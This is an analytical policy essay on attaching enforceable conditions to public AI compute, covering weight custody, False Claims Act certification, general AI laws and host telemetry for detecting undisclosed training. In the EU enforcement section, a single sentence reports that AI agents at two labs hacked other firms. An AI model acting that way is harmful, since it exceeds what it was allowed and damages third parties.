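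A state that wants to release a model openly can still hold the weights in custody until safety tests are finished. The Department of Energy says of its own laboratories that open weights let an institution run a model itself, but that the institution must still provide permissions, audit logs and other controls. Those controls cover only the copies the institution runs.

### Theft and the power of the host

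A leak has the same effect as a release, so the effectiveness of custody depends on the host's security. Belfield argued for secure joint facilities partly because private ones were poorly secured. In 2024, Belfield wrote that no AI company had yet reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a company could probably stop criminal groups and disloyal staff.

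Public research clusters are also vulnerable, because thousands of people at many universities have accounts. In May 2020, intruders with stolen logins forced several European centres, including Britain's ARCHER service and Switzerland's CSCS, to shut out external users. A host that stores many companies' models is also a more attractive target than any one company.

The risk of theft depends partly on whether custody adds a copy of the weights or replaces one. If each place that holds the weights has a 2 per cent chance of theft per year, depositing a second copy with the government raises the total risk to almost 4 per cent. Keeping the only copy on a public cluster leaves it at 2 per cent, provided the cluster is as secure as the developer would have been. Los Alamos is probably much more secure than a public cluster or a developer, but customers can't reach a commercial model on a classified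 network.

A host also gains power over the developer's business. It could delay an update, read customers' requests or favour a rival, and even a host with good intentions may have other priorities. When Los Alamos moved Venado to its secure network for weapons work, it cut off several research projects using the machine. A startup running the only copy of its model there would have lost its product. The agreement therefore needs to guarantee a level of service, keep customers' requests private and let an independent body settle disputes.

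### Custody for a fixed period

Strong developers can refuse custody because they don't need the compute. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reported in October that companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were giving resources to the programme. They were supplying compute to the government, so an offer of public compute in return for their weights would hardly tempt them. OpenAI was willing to place a copy of a model at Los Alamos, but it gained a prominent user by doing so and gave up none of its sales elsewhere.

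Smaller developers may accept custody if it ends on a fixed date. Models lose commercial value quickly as better ones appear, so a short period of custody can cover most of the time when control matters. Suppose a model could earn $40 million in its first year and half the previous year's amount in each year after that, or about $80 million in total. Two years of custody, the same length as the Energy Department's limit on foreign transfers, would cover the years in which the model could earn $60 million of that.

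A developer that couldn't sell the model during those two years would give up $60 million in sales for a $50 million grant, so it would decline the grant. If the public host served the developer's customers and passed on the revenue, and the slower service reduced sales by a tenth, custody would cost the developer only $6 million. The developer would also want the host to hand over the weights automatically at the end of the two years, because otherwise officials could keep the model by doing nothing.

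## Punishing false certifications under the US False Claims Act

When a developer keeps its own weights, the state has to rely partly on what the developer tells it about them. In the United States, lying to the government can cost a company far more than breaking a contract with it. Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863, after suppliers cheated the Union Army. Under the Act, a company that knowingly lies to get federal money or property now owes three times the government's loss. Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds.

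An agency can use the Act by requiring developers to certify in a signed statement that they have met the conditions on their compute. Supporters think this deters breaches better than the threat of a contract claim. Congress set the damages multiple by statute, so the contract rule against penalties doesn't apply. The Act's whistleblower reward also gives engineers who know about a breach a reason to report it, which raises p, the chance of detection.

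### What the government has to prove

The U.S. Code's *False claims* defines a "claim" as any request or demand for money or property made to an official, or to a contractor that is using federal money or property for a government programme. The claim must be false or fraudulent, or the developer must have used a false statement to support it.

The developer must also have known that the statement was false. Deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard count as knowledge, and the government doesn't have to prove a specific intent to defraud. Under a 2023 Supreme Court decision, knowledge depends on what the company believed at the time. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes how an appeals court applied this to a drug maker accused of misreporting its prices. The company had asked the agency to change a rule, and the agency had declined and allegedly issued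 guidance stressing the rule. The court let the case proceed because this suggested that the company knew its reading was probably wrong. An AI developer that asks whether a testing condition covers fine-tuned versions, and is told that it does, would similarly struggle to claim later that it had misunderstood the condition.

Finally, the falsehood must be material, meaning it could influence whether the government pays. A typing error in a report wouldn't normally be material.

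The government only has to show that its case is more likely true than not. Before suing, it can demand documents and testimony, so it can investigate a company even if the award contains no audit right.

Each violation also carries a penalty of between $14,308 and $28,619, according to eCFR. These 2025 amounts still apply because Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told agencies to skip the 2026 increase after a government shutdown left a gap in the price data. Such penalties add up for a clinic that sends Medicare thousands of false bills, but a developer that signs five false certificates faces at most about $143,000 in penalties, so nearly all of the deterrence comes from the triple damages.

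### Promises and reports

A developer that sincerely promises to publish its model but changes its mind two years later has broken a contract but hasn't lied. In *Lynn v. City of Detroit*, decided in April 2026, private plaintiffs alleged that performance reports for the city's disabled transport service used a 40-minute pickup window when the federal rule allowed 30 minutes. Detroit had signed a document in which it "agrees to comply" with federal requirements. Gibson Dunn reports that the court held this to be a promise about the future, which could not support a fraud claim. A statement in the present tense was added to the document in 2019, too late to cover the conduct in dispute.

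A promise can be fraudulent if the developer never meant to keep it. Some appeals courts accept this theory under the Act, though the court in the Detroit case never has. The theory also requires evidence of what the company's leaders intended when they signed.

A false report about the past is much easier to prove than a false promise about the future. If the agency releases compute in tranches, it can require the developer to certify its compliance so far before each one. A developer that has secretly given away its weights must then admit it, stop asking for compute, or lie to get the next tranche.

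*Feldman v. van Gorp* (2012) concerned a National Institutes of Health research grant to Cornell's medical college for a training programme that was supposed to emphasise HIV and AIDS. A former trainee sued, saying that the programme offered little of that training. The jury found the renewal applications for the last three years false, but did not find the original application fraudulent. An appeals court agreed that the government had lost everything it paid in those years, and the defendants owed three times that amount.

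### Half-truths and the Escobar case

A developer can also mislead the government by leaving something out. The leading case is *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), which began after the death of a teenager treated at a Massachusetts mental health clinic. The clinic had billed Medicaid using codes for particular kinds of counselling and staff, without mentioning that many of the staff lacked the required qualifications.

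The Supreme Court accepted that such a bill could be fraudulent even without an express statement about compliance, a theory known as implied certification. The theory applies at least where a claim makes specific representations about what the claimant provided, and those representations are misleading because the claimant doesn't disclose that it broke a requirement. A developer that writes "please release 400,000 GPU hours" represents very little, but a request for hours to continue work on "a model that has completed safety testing" is a half-truth if the developer leaves out the tests it skipped.

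The Court also made materiality demanding, because it didn't want the Act to punish "garden-variety breaches of contract or regulatory violations". An agency can't make every condition material just by labelling it essential. If it keeps paying in full when it knows that recipients are breaking a condition, that is strong evidence that the condition isn't material. Overlooking small breaches can therefore weaken the agency's case against a large one. For example, if it releases the next tranche to three developers that it knows have filed no safety results, a fourth that filed false results can cite those decisions in its defence.

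### Lies told after the compute has run out

Tying certificates to tranches of compute works only until the last tranche. After that, the developer is no longer requesting anything, so a false annual report about its later conduct doesn't support a claim under the Act.

Another provision of the Act partly fills this gap by making a company liable if it knowingly conceals an obligation to pay the government, or uses a false statement to avoid or reduce one. In March 2026 a South Carolina jury returned a $15 million verdict, before tripling, against the contractor Fluor for avoiding its duty to pay for lost government property.

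But the debt has to exist. The Act defines an obligation as an "established duty", which can arise from a contract or grant even if the amount isn't yet fixed. In *Palmer v. Tata Consulting Services* (2026), a private plaintiff accused an IT company of applying for cheap visas when it should have applied for expensive ones. The court rejected the claim because the company would have owed the higher fees only if it had applied for the expensive visas.

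A clause that lets an agency demand repayment after a breach could fail for the same reason, since the developer may owe nothing until the agency makes that demand. The award can avoid this by creating the debt at the start, as in a sale of compute on credit. Suppose the developer owes $50 million from the first day, and the agency cancels $10 million for each year in which the developer certifies that it has kept the weights from foreign buyers. A false certificate then reduces an existing debt, even if the developer used up the compute years earlier.

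### Whether computing time is "money or property"

The Act doesn't define property, and none of the leading cases settles whether computing time on a government machine counts.

A developer accused of lying could argue that it received a service rather than money or property, since the government still has its chips. Congress could also have written "thing of value" in the Act, as it did in the federal theft statute. In *United States v. McNinch* (1958), the Supreme Court held that an application for federal insurance on a home loan wasn't a claim, because a claim normally means a demand for money or for a transfer of public property. In 1977 Virginia's Supreme Court overturned the larceny conviction of a graduate student who had used a university computer without permission, because computer time wasn't goods that could be stolen. Virginia's legislature changed the law the next year.

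The government has a somewhat better argument from *Kelly v. United States* (2020). That case concerned wire fraud, which also requires a scheme to obtain "money or property". The Supreme Court said that a government's right to its employees' time and labour can qualify, as when a mayor uses deception to get city workers to renovate his daughter's house. Chip time seems at least as much like property as a worker's time. The Justice Department has also brought a case over unpaid services, accusing a marketing company in May 2026 of using counterfeit stamps on millions of letters, according to Gibson Dunn. The allegation is still unproven, and unpaid postage may count as a debt anyway.

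In *Wisconsin Bell v. Heath* (2025), the Supreme Court held that requests for subsidies for internet access in schools and libraries were claims under the Act. The subsidies came from a privately run fund that telephone companies mostly paid for, but more than $100 million had come from the US Treasury. By the same logic, a cluster that the government shares with private partners could fall under the Act if federal money paid for part of it. But the subsidies were money, so the Court didn't address whether computing time is property.

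An agency can largely avoid the question by giving the developer a credit in dollars and paying a cloud company's bills, or by selling the compute on credit. Criminal law also applies to anyone who wilfully makes a materially false statement to a federal agency, with a penalty of up to five years in prison, whether or not money or property is involved. But prosecutors must prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt, and insiders can't bring the case themselves.

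### What triple damages cost a developer

If the developer in the running example lied to get its whole $50 million allocation, triple damages would be $150 million. When p and q are both one half, the expected penalty is only $37.5 million, the same as for the triple repayment considered earlier, while the developer gains $200 million. Even if punishment were certain, the developer would still be $50 million ahead.

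The damages also depend on when the developer first lied, because they cover only the losses the lie caused the government. The next table divides the allocation into five tranches of $10 million and leaves out the small per-claim penalties.

| When the lying starts | Government's loss | Triple damages | Expected cost if the state punishes one in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first tranche | $50 million | $150 million | $37.5 million |
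| Before the third tranche | $30 million | $90 million | $22.5 million |
| Before the fifth tranche | $10 million | $30 million | $7.5 million |
| After the fifth, with no debt outstanding | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the fifth, to escape a $50 million debt | $50 million | $150 million | $37.5 million |

These figures are closer to a maximum than to a typical result. The government often settles for about twice its loss. A court can also reduce damages to twice the loss if the company reports the violation within 30 days of learning of it, before it knows of any investigation, and cooperates fully.

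The government can also debar a company for a false certificate. By the earlier estimate, losing three years of allocations worth $50 million each would cost the developer about $122 million. Triple damages would bring the total penalty to $272 million, which would deter the breach if the state punished more than 74 per cent of such lies.

The Act applies to "any person", so an executive who knowingly signs a false certificate can be liable too. A well-funded developer can afford $150 million, but its head of safety probably can't. In May 2026 a psychiatric hospital operator, its founder and two executives agreed to pay $32 million over Medicare payments they had allegedly kept, and accepted a ten-year exclusion from federal health programmes. Requiring a named executive to sign may therefore deter false certification more than raising the damages multiple would, unless the company promises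 to cover the executive's losses.

### Insiders who can sue

An insider who wins usually receives 15 to 30 per cent of the recovery, which on $150 million is $22.5 million to $45 million. According to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*, private plaintiffs filed a record 1,297 suits in the year to September 2025, and the government opened 401 investigations. Suits that private plaintiffs had started produced more than $5.3 billion of that year's recoveries.

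These numbers are weaker evidence about AI than they might seem, because more than $5.7 billion of the total involved health care, where patients' records and standard billing codes make fraud easier to trace. More than 45 per cent of private suits since October 2023 have come from data miners, who look for signs of fraud in public data and may have no inside knowledge. A developer's secret transfer of weights wouldn't appear in such data.

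Research and cybersecurity cases are more similar to state-provided compute. Duke University paid $112.5 million in 2019 to settle allegations that it had used fabricated data to get and keep federal research grants. The former laboratory analyst whose private suit began the case received $33.75 million of it. In 2025 MORSECORP, a defence contractor, agreed to pay $4.6 million over its cybersecurity, also after a private suit. The company had reported a score of 104 out of a possible 110, but a consultant later put it at minus 142, and the company took almost a year to correct the official record.

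A reward of $22.5 million may not persuade an engineer at a successful AI company to sue. If the engineer thinks the suit has a one in five chance of succeeding, the expected reward is $4.5 million, before legal costs and years of waiting, so someone with $5 million in company shares might keep quiet.

The Act forbids employers to punish workers for trying to stop fraud, but that protection can fail. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks at Ventavia, which ran test sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, and repeatedly told her supervisors about problems with the trial. Ventavia fired her on the day she contacted the drug regulator. *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C* (Willett, 2026) upheld the dismissal of her retaliation claim. The lower court had found that she adequately alleged neither protected activity nor Ventavia's knowledge of it.

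### Who controls a private suit

Jackson also sued over the vaccine trials on the government's behalf. The government first declined to join the case, then intervened to have it dismissed. It argued that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden its agencies. In November 2026 the appeals court upheld the dismissal.

Private suits therefore raise p more reliably than q. If an engineer sued a developer that the government relied on for defence work, officials could ask the court to dismiss the case, and the court would have to agree in all but exceptional circumstances. But officials would have to make the request openly and the engineer would have a chance to be heard, whereas officials can overlook an ordinary breach of contract by doing nothing.

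Some defendants argue that private suits are unconstitutional. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, sued her employer in 2019 over allegedly false diagnosis codes sent to Medicare. In 2024 a Florida judge dismissed the case, holding that anyone who sues for the United States is a federal officer and needs a proper appointment. An appeals court reversed that ruling on 1 September 2026. Branch (2026) reasoned in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* that such plaintiffs hold no continuing office, because their role ends with the case and nobody can take it over.

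The court sent two other arguments back to the Florida judge: that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, and that the president has too little control over private plaintiffs to ensure that they execute the law faithfully. Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) predicts that these questions will reach the Supreme Court, where three justices have invited a closer look. An appeal in a Texas case was pending in early September, and an appeals court in Philadelphia had sent a third case to a mediator. Private suits remain available for now, and the Justice Department defends them. If the Supreme Court struck them down, the government could still sue, but it would lose its main source of inside information.

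### Writing a certificate that can be proved false

Critics of using the Act for AI safety point out that many safety promises are too vague to be false. If a developer certifies that it tested its model "adequately", it can find an expert who agrees. Companies may also worry about how officials will use a broad certification. In April 2026 a technology company paid about $17.1 million to settle allegations that its diversity programmes broke anti-discrimination terms in its federal contracts. A developer with enough chips of its own might decline public compute rather than certify that it obeys every federal rule.

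A narrow certificate deals with much of this. For a fourth tranche, it might read:

> By 1 March 2027, the company had run all 14 tests in Annex A on the model file identified in Annex B. Annex C contains every result. Since 1 September 2026, neither the company nor any affiliate has given a copy of that file, or of any model trained from it, to anyone not listed in Annex D. I asked the heads of security and sales before signing. I understand that the agency will not release the fourth tranche unless these statements are true.

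Each sentence describes the past or present, so if one is false, the developer can't defend it as merely a broken promise. Annex B would give the file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents, so that the developer can't test one model and certify another. The sentence about asking colleagues makes it harder for the executive to plead ignorance. The last sentence helps show materiality, provided the agency withholds compute in practice when a certificate is missing or wrong.

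The narrow version also covers less. A developer can run all 14 tests, report the results honestly and still release a dangerous model that a fifteenth test would have caught. The agency can add that test before the next tranche, but after the last tranche it can add it only if the award reserved the right to.

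## The case for acting before the compute is used, or through general law

Some critics conclude that the state shouldn't rely on later enforcement, because conditions are so hard to add or enforce once the compute has run out. They think the state should get what it wants from a developer before giving it access, and leave lasting duties such as safety testing to laws that bind every developer.

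### Bargaining before the award

A developer accepts a new condition only if refusing would cost it more. Suppose an allocation is worth $50 million to a developer and a condition would cost it $30 million. Before the award, the developer will agree because it still gains $20 million. Once it has used half of the compute, the remaining $25 million no longer covers the cost. Once it has used all of it, it has no reason to accept even a condition that costs $1. The Indian company that refused to start before signing recognized that a developer can lose bargaining power in the same way.

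The state also has little to detect or prove at this stage. If a developer has to sign a licence, issue a warrant or publish an earlier model before it gets access, the state keeps its account closed until it does. In the deterrence test, p and q are both close to 1.

But nobody can test or publish a model that doesn't exist yet, and officials are best placed to set conditions before they award the compute, when they know least about which ones they need. *One Bad NOFO?* (Bateyko and Levy, 2025) describes an example from the US housing department, HUD, which gave public housing officials money for security cameras to reduce crime. Some of them used the cameras to watch tenants, with facial recognition in some cases, and to collect evidence for evictions. Members of Congress asked HUD to step in, but the officials had broken no rule of the grant, so HUD could only ban automated surveillance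 in future grants.

Bateyko and Levy studied how often US agencies set such rules in advance. They collected 40,514 notices of funding opportunities from 2009 to 2024. Agencies use these notices to announce grants and their terms. After a keyword search and a manual check, the researchers kept 407 that funded AI or encouraged recipients to use it. Only nine, about 2 per cent, had review criteria or restrictions specific to AI. One required developers of tools against human trafficking to hand over their prototypes for outside auditing. Another, from the Library of Congress, barred recipients from using generative AI to make teaching materials.

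Bateyko and Levy stress that these early terms matter because agencies "rarely can add new rules after funding begins". Their sample excludes defence and intelligence agencies, and it has no notices from the National Science Foundation or the National Institutes of Health, which pay for much basic research. Only 60 of the 407 notices had an AI tool as a main outcome, so few resemble an award of compute for training a model. The study is good evidence that agencies neglect the moment when they have the most bargaining power, but much weaker evidence on whether conditions work, because the agencies had hardly tried any.

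### Changing the terms afterwards

A US grant agreement is a contract, and an amendment takes effect only if both sides agree, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Conditioning Federal Grant Awards* (2025). Agencies usually get the chance to change other terms when they add another year's money. Providing compute in tranches would create the same opportunity. An agency can also impose closer supervision before any breach if it considers a recipient high-risk.

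Two court decisions in the summer of 2026 dealt with agencies that went further. HUD and the transport department had told 31 cities, counties and local agencies to accept new conditions on grants they had already won, or lose the money. In *County of King v. Turner*, McKeown (2026) upheld most of a preliminary order blocking those conditions, because Congress probably hadn't given the departments the power to impose them. One of the three judges would have allowed most of the conditions.

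The blocked terms included a statement by recipients that their compliance with anti-discrimination law was "material" under the False Claims Act. The court found no basis for this statement in the statute the government relied on. An agency that wants AI developers to sign a similar statement would therefore be safer if Congress had authorised it, even if the agency asks for it before the award.

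The other case, *State of New Jersey v. United States Office of Management and Budget*, concerned a standard clause that lets agencies end an award that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". Talwani (2026) held that this means the goals and priorities identified when the agency made the award, not ones it adopted later. Dorsey & Whitney's *Court limits termination of existing grants* points out that agencies can still set new priorities for future awards and end a grant when the recipient breaks its terms. The plaintiffs in both cases were public bodies, so a company might fare differently, but much of the reasoning concerned the agencies' powers and the grant rules, which would matter to a company too.

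A legislature has more freedom than an agency to change the rules later. In late 2008 the United States created TARP, a bank rescue programme, and then imposed what a report published by the US Congress calls "sweeping restrictions" on executive pay at institutions that took the money. The timing argument is therefore much stronger against officials working from a signed agreement than against lawmakers willing to change the rules.

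### Who accepts strict terms

Conditions apply only to developers that take the compute. Suppose a state offers the same allocation to a startup and to a large AI company. The compute is worth $50 million to the startup, which has few chips, but $30 million to the large company, which has plenty and would have to adapt its software to an unfamiliar machine. The state can attach strict terms, including publication of the model weights, or light terms that require only reports.

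| | Startup | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the compute | $50 million | $30 million |
| Cost of the strict terms | $20 million | $500 million |
| Cost of the light terms | $1 million | $10 million |
| Decision under strict terms | Accepts | Declines |
| Decision under light terms | Accepts | Accepts |

The large company declines the strict terms because it needs the compute less than the startup does and would lose more sales by publishing. To get the company to accept those terms, the state would have to offer compute worth more than $500 million to it. If the state instead softens the terms for everyone, it gives up the startup's model, which it could have had under the strict terms.

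Weak enforcement gives the large company a reason to sign strict terms it would otherwise refuse, and then break them. If the only sanction is repaying $50 million and the state punishes one breach in four, the company can expect to pay $12.5 million for compute worth $30 million. A long list of prominent applicants therefore isn't good news in itself, since some may be counting on the state not to punish breaches.

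The bank rescue provides some evidence of this selection effect. *Assessing TARP* (Bayazitova and Shivdasani, 2012) found that strong banks opted out of the government's share purchases, and that worries about pay limits led banks to reject the money or leave the programme. Hayward (2012) reports on another study, of 263 listed banks that had won approval. The 35 that turned the money down tended to pay their chief executives more. They then lent as much as the banks that accepted, and their finances were as strong. This was a fair result for a rescue fund, because the government saved money that these banks didn't need, but it would be a poor one for a state that wanted to influence the strongest firms.

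TSMC, Intel's Taiwanese rival, responded in a similar way in August 2025, when the US government was seeking a tenth of Intel in return for subsidies. TSMC executives discussed returning the roughly $6.6 billion in subsidies their company had received if the government demanded shares, according to *TSMC considers returning US subsidies over govt. equity stake* (2025), an Investing.com report that cites The Wall Street Journal. The Taipei Times (2025) quoted an unnamed US official as saying that companies raising their American investment, as TSMC had, would not face pressure to give up equity, so TSMC, the stronger company, avoided the condition without returning its subsidies.

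Drug research is often cited as a further example, though it offers weaker evidence. From 1989 to 1995 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked companies in joint research agreements to price the resulting drugs reasonably. Critics say the clause drove companies away, because the number of agreements rose from 32 in 1995 to 153 in 1997, after NIH dropped it. *The number of standard and material CRADAs executed by the NIH* (Love, 2021) shows that 121 of the 153 were a new type of agreement for sharing research materials. The other 32 were standard agreements, the same number as in 1995.

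Love's figures are still consistent with the pricing clause having had a modest effect. NIH signed an average of 32 standard agreements a year from 1990 to 1995, and about 41 a year over the next six years. But the numbers rose and fell for many reasons, and we can't tell from a count whether the companies that stayed away were the strongest ones. The clause was also vague, so companies may have worried about it less than they would about a firm duty to publish a model.

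### Duties for every developer

Conditions that bind only recipients also put them at a disadvantage. If testing costs the startup $5 million and its competitors needn't do any, the state has raised the costs of the company it meant to help. A law can impose testing, reporting and incident disclosure on every large developer, whoever paid for the chips.

The EU has the widest powers of this kind. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, get access to the models for evaluation and require changes that reduce risk (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can also commission independent evaluations that cover source code (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The powers apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and a company can be fined separately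 for refusing to answer a request for information (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers also send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from their internal use of models, according to the National Law Review. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer is liable if it fails to follow its own published safety framework. New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours and set up an office to evaluate large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. It takes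 effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The next table sets these laws beside a contract for $50 million of compute, for a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | How the state gets information | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute contract | Developers that sign | Whatever the contract allows | $50 million if it only requires repayment, more if courts accept a larger sum |
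| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Compulsory requests and access to models | $300 million (3 per cent of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is higher) |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties on those above $500 million in revenue | Incident reports and published documents | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, with the same revenue threshold | Incident reports and a new oversight office | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

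The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. If a developer gained $200 million by hiding an incident until after a product launch, a $1 million fine wouldn't deter it, even if the state caught every such case. A simple repayment clause could cost the developer fifty times as much. The two state laws probably work mainly by making problems public, so that customers, investors and other regulators can act on them.

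The EU's maximum fine would deter the same breach if the AI Office imposed it in more than two-thirds of cases. The fine also rises with revenue, so it keeps up with a company that outgrows its grant. The AI Office can also restrict access to the European market, which may be the bigger threat. Even a developer that has its own chips and can do without public compute needs customers. If a fifth of the developer's sales came from the EU, losing them would cost it $2 billion a year.

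Enforcing general laws depends on detection and political will as much as enforcing contracts does. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under the EU AI Act on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received them (Mills, 2026, in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). In October the Office turned to safety incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the Act's first enforcement test. The companies' AI agents had hacked other firms, and lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches (Constantin, 2026, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). By late November the European Commission was questioning both companies, and campaigners were urging EU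 leaders to back full enforcement (Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). No fine has been publicly reported so far.

### What contracts can do that laws don't

Defenders of grant conditions reply that a state may wait years for a law, or never get one. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect two years later. The EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge opened on 13 February 2026 and had a winner by 19 June, with binding terms to follow. The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. Mills reports that two senators introduced a bill in September with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, or about $91 million for a breach lasting a year, but it has not become law. Outside audits under the White House Accord depend on voluntary commitments.

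Powerful developers can also weaken a law before it applies to them. California's legislature cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing it, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. After New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, the state amended it to reduce the penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). A signed contract is harder to weaken, because the rule that stops an agency from adding terms also stops the developer from dropping them.

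Contracts can include conditions that no general AI law imposes. The European Commission announced that the Grand Challenge winner must build an open-source model covering all 24 official EU languages. A law requiring every AI company to publish its model weights or support all those languages would meet far more resistance, and probably should, since most of those companies received no public compute.

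Contracts and general laws also cover different companies. A startup like Tilde, with a fairly small model and modest revenue, falls below the thresholds for the main duties in both American laws, but it may want public compute badly enough to accept strict contract terms. Companies above the thresholds are the most likely to decline such terms, so a state that relied only on contracts would miss the largest developers. If it relied only on these laws, it would require little of many of the developers it supports.

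A condition can also begin in a contract and move into law once officials have seen it work. The AI Now Institute's *Condition Future Federal Investment in AI on Guarantees for the Public* proposes that Congress attach enforceable conditions to all federal investment in AI firms. That would remove the doubt about agencies' authority, but it would not cover companies that take no federal support. Alternatively, a compute agreement could require a large developer to include its testing promises in the framework it publishes under SB 53. California's attorney general could then sue if the developer broke those promises after the compute had run out, although the developer can revise its framework.

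### Evidence that would favour each side

The critics' case would be stronger if leading developers avoided compute programmes with strict terms but joined similar ones with light terms. It would also be stronger if the AI Office got OpenAI and Anthropic to make a costly change, since that would show a general law working on companies that don't need the state's chips. If the inquiry produces only an exchange of letters, the Act's broad powers will look less impressive.

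Defenders of contracts need examples of a well-resourced developer that accepts strict terms and still honours them several years after its last allocation, or of a state that enforces such terms against a developer that doesn't. The best test would compare a contractual duty with the same duty under general law. If recipients with a contractual duty to report incidents reported more of them than similar companies bound only by general law, the contract would be adding something.

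Agencies could collect some of this evidence cheaply by asking eligible developers why they didn't apply. Researchers were able to study the bank rescue because they knew which approved banks had refused the money. Compute programmes usually announce their winners and sometimes the number of applicants, but these announcements leave out developers that read the terms and decided to use their own chips.

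## What logs and training records can prove about a finished model

Requiring a developer to publish the model it trained with public compute achieves little if the state can't tell which model that is. The developer could publish a weak model and keep a better one, claiming to have trained the better one on its own chips. To rule this out, the state needs evidence of what ran on its machines and which weights those runs produced.

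### What the host can see

The state has an advantage over a regulator of private data centres because the state, or a company it pays, runs the cluster's operating system, storage and network, and the developer is only a tenant. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) treats monitoring a tenant and monitoring a company that owns its machines as separate problems. A tenant controls only its own programs, but an owner controls all the software on its machines, so a regulator can trust readings from those machines only if special hardware protects them.

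*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that cloud companies keep records for AI regulators, much as airlines keep records of their passengers. Cloud companies already hold billing and technical data, which are probably enough to estimate how much compute a customer used and whether it was training a large model. These data don't show what the customer trained on or which safety tests it ran. The cloud company needs access to the customer's code and data to learn that, and a state can make this access a condition of opening the account.

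A state that rents its machines has less of this advantage. South Korea rented chips from SK Telecom and Naver, which were both competing in its tournament. A state that rents has to require logging in its contract with the cloud company, and it needs someone independent to check the logs of any supplier that also receives compute.

The next table lists the records that a host can keep.

| Record | What it can establish | Main cost | What the host learns |
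|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler and billing log: who ran which job, when, and on how many chips | How much public compute each project used | Almost none, since hosts keep it anyway | Size and timing of the developer's experiments |
| Chip telemetry: regular readings of power, temperature and activity | Whether a job was probably training a model | Some storage, plus sensors if the host wants an outside check | The rough type of work |
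| Checkpoints: copies of the model saved during training | Which versions existed, and when | Storage | The whole model, unless the host keeps only hashes |
| Hash-chained log | That nobody has edited the records since | Almost none | Nothing new |
| Attestation: a chip's signed statement of what software it is running | That a job ran an approved program | Suitable chips and staff time | Which program ran |
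| Full training record: code, settings, data and checkpoints | That this data and code produced this model | Storage, and repeating part of the training | Nearly everything, unless the check takes place on a sealed machine |

### Jobs and hours

A scheduler queues jobs on a cluster and assigns chips to them. On TX-Gaia, a cluster with 448 chips, the scheduler records when each job was submitted, when it started and ended, and which resources it received. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that jobs longer than a day used 70 per cent of the cluster's GPU hours. If other clusters are similar, an auditor could cover most of the compute by checking only the long jobs.

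These records also make it possible to check a developer's account of how it trained a model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of training data. Training a model with 30 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens would therefore take about 3.6 × 10²³ operations. If each GPU sustained 50 trillion operations a second, that would take about 2 million GPU hours.

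Now suppose the log shows only 1 million hours. Either the chips ran twice as efficiently as expected, the developer used less data than it reported, or about half of the training happened elsewhere. Readings from the chips can help test the first explanation. Officials can't use the log to distinguish between the other two, but they can ask about the specific discrepancy.

If the log records 2 million hours and the published model needed only 500,000, the developer may have used the rest on failed experiments or to train a second model that it hasn't mentioned.

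### Telling training from other work

To find unmentioned models, the host needs to know which jobs were training. Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier, a program that sorts jobs into types, using nine readings that recent Nvidia chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. They took each reading once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. The classifier separated training from other jobs with 98.2 per cent accuracy, and was almost as accurate with five seconds of data as with thirty.

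Taking the readings didn't measurably slow the chips. WAVE, an earlier method, identifies families of AI models as they answer requests. It reads more detailed counters and increases running time by 1,200 to 5,300 per cent, which no developer would accept on a long training run.

Storage isn't a serious obstacle either. Nine four-byte readings a second over 2 million GPU hours take up about 260 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) describes a large academic cluster that already matches second-by-second chip readings to scheduler records, with negligible overhead.

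False alarms are more of a problem. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of runs that weren't training. A cluster with 10,000 such jobs a month would get about 300 false alarms. The host could discard most of them by checking the scheduler log, since a ten-minute job on one chip can't have trained a large model.

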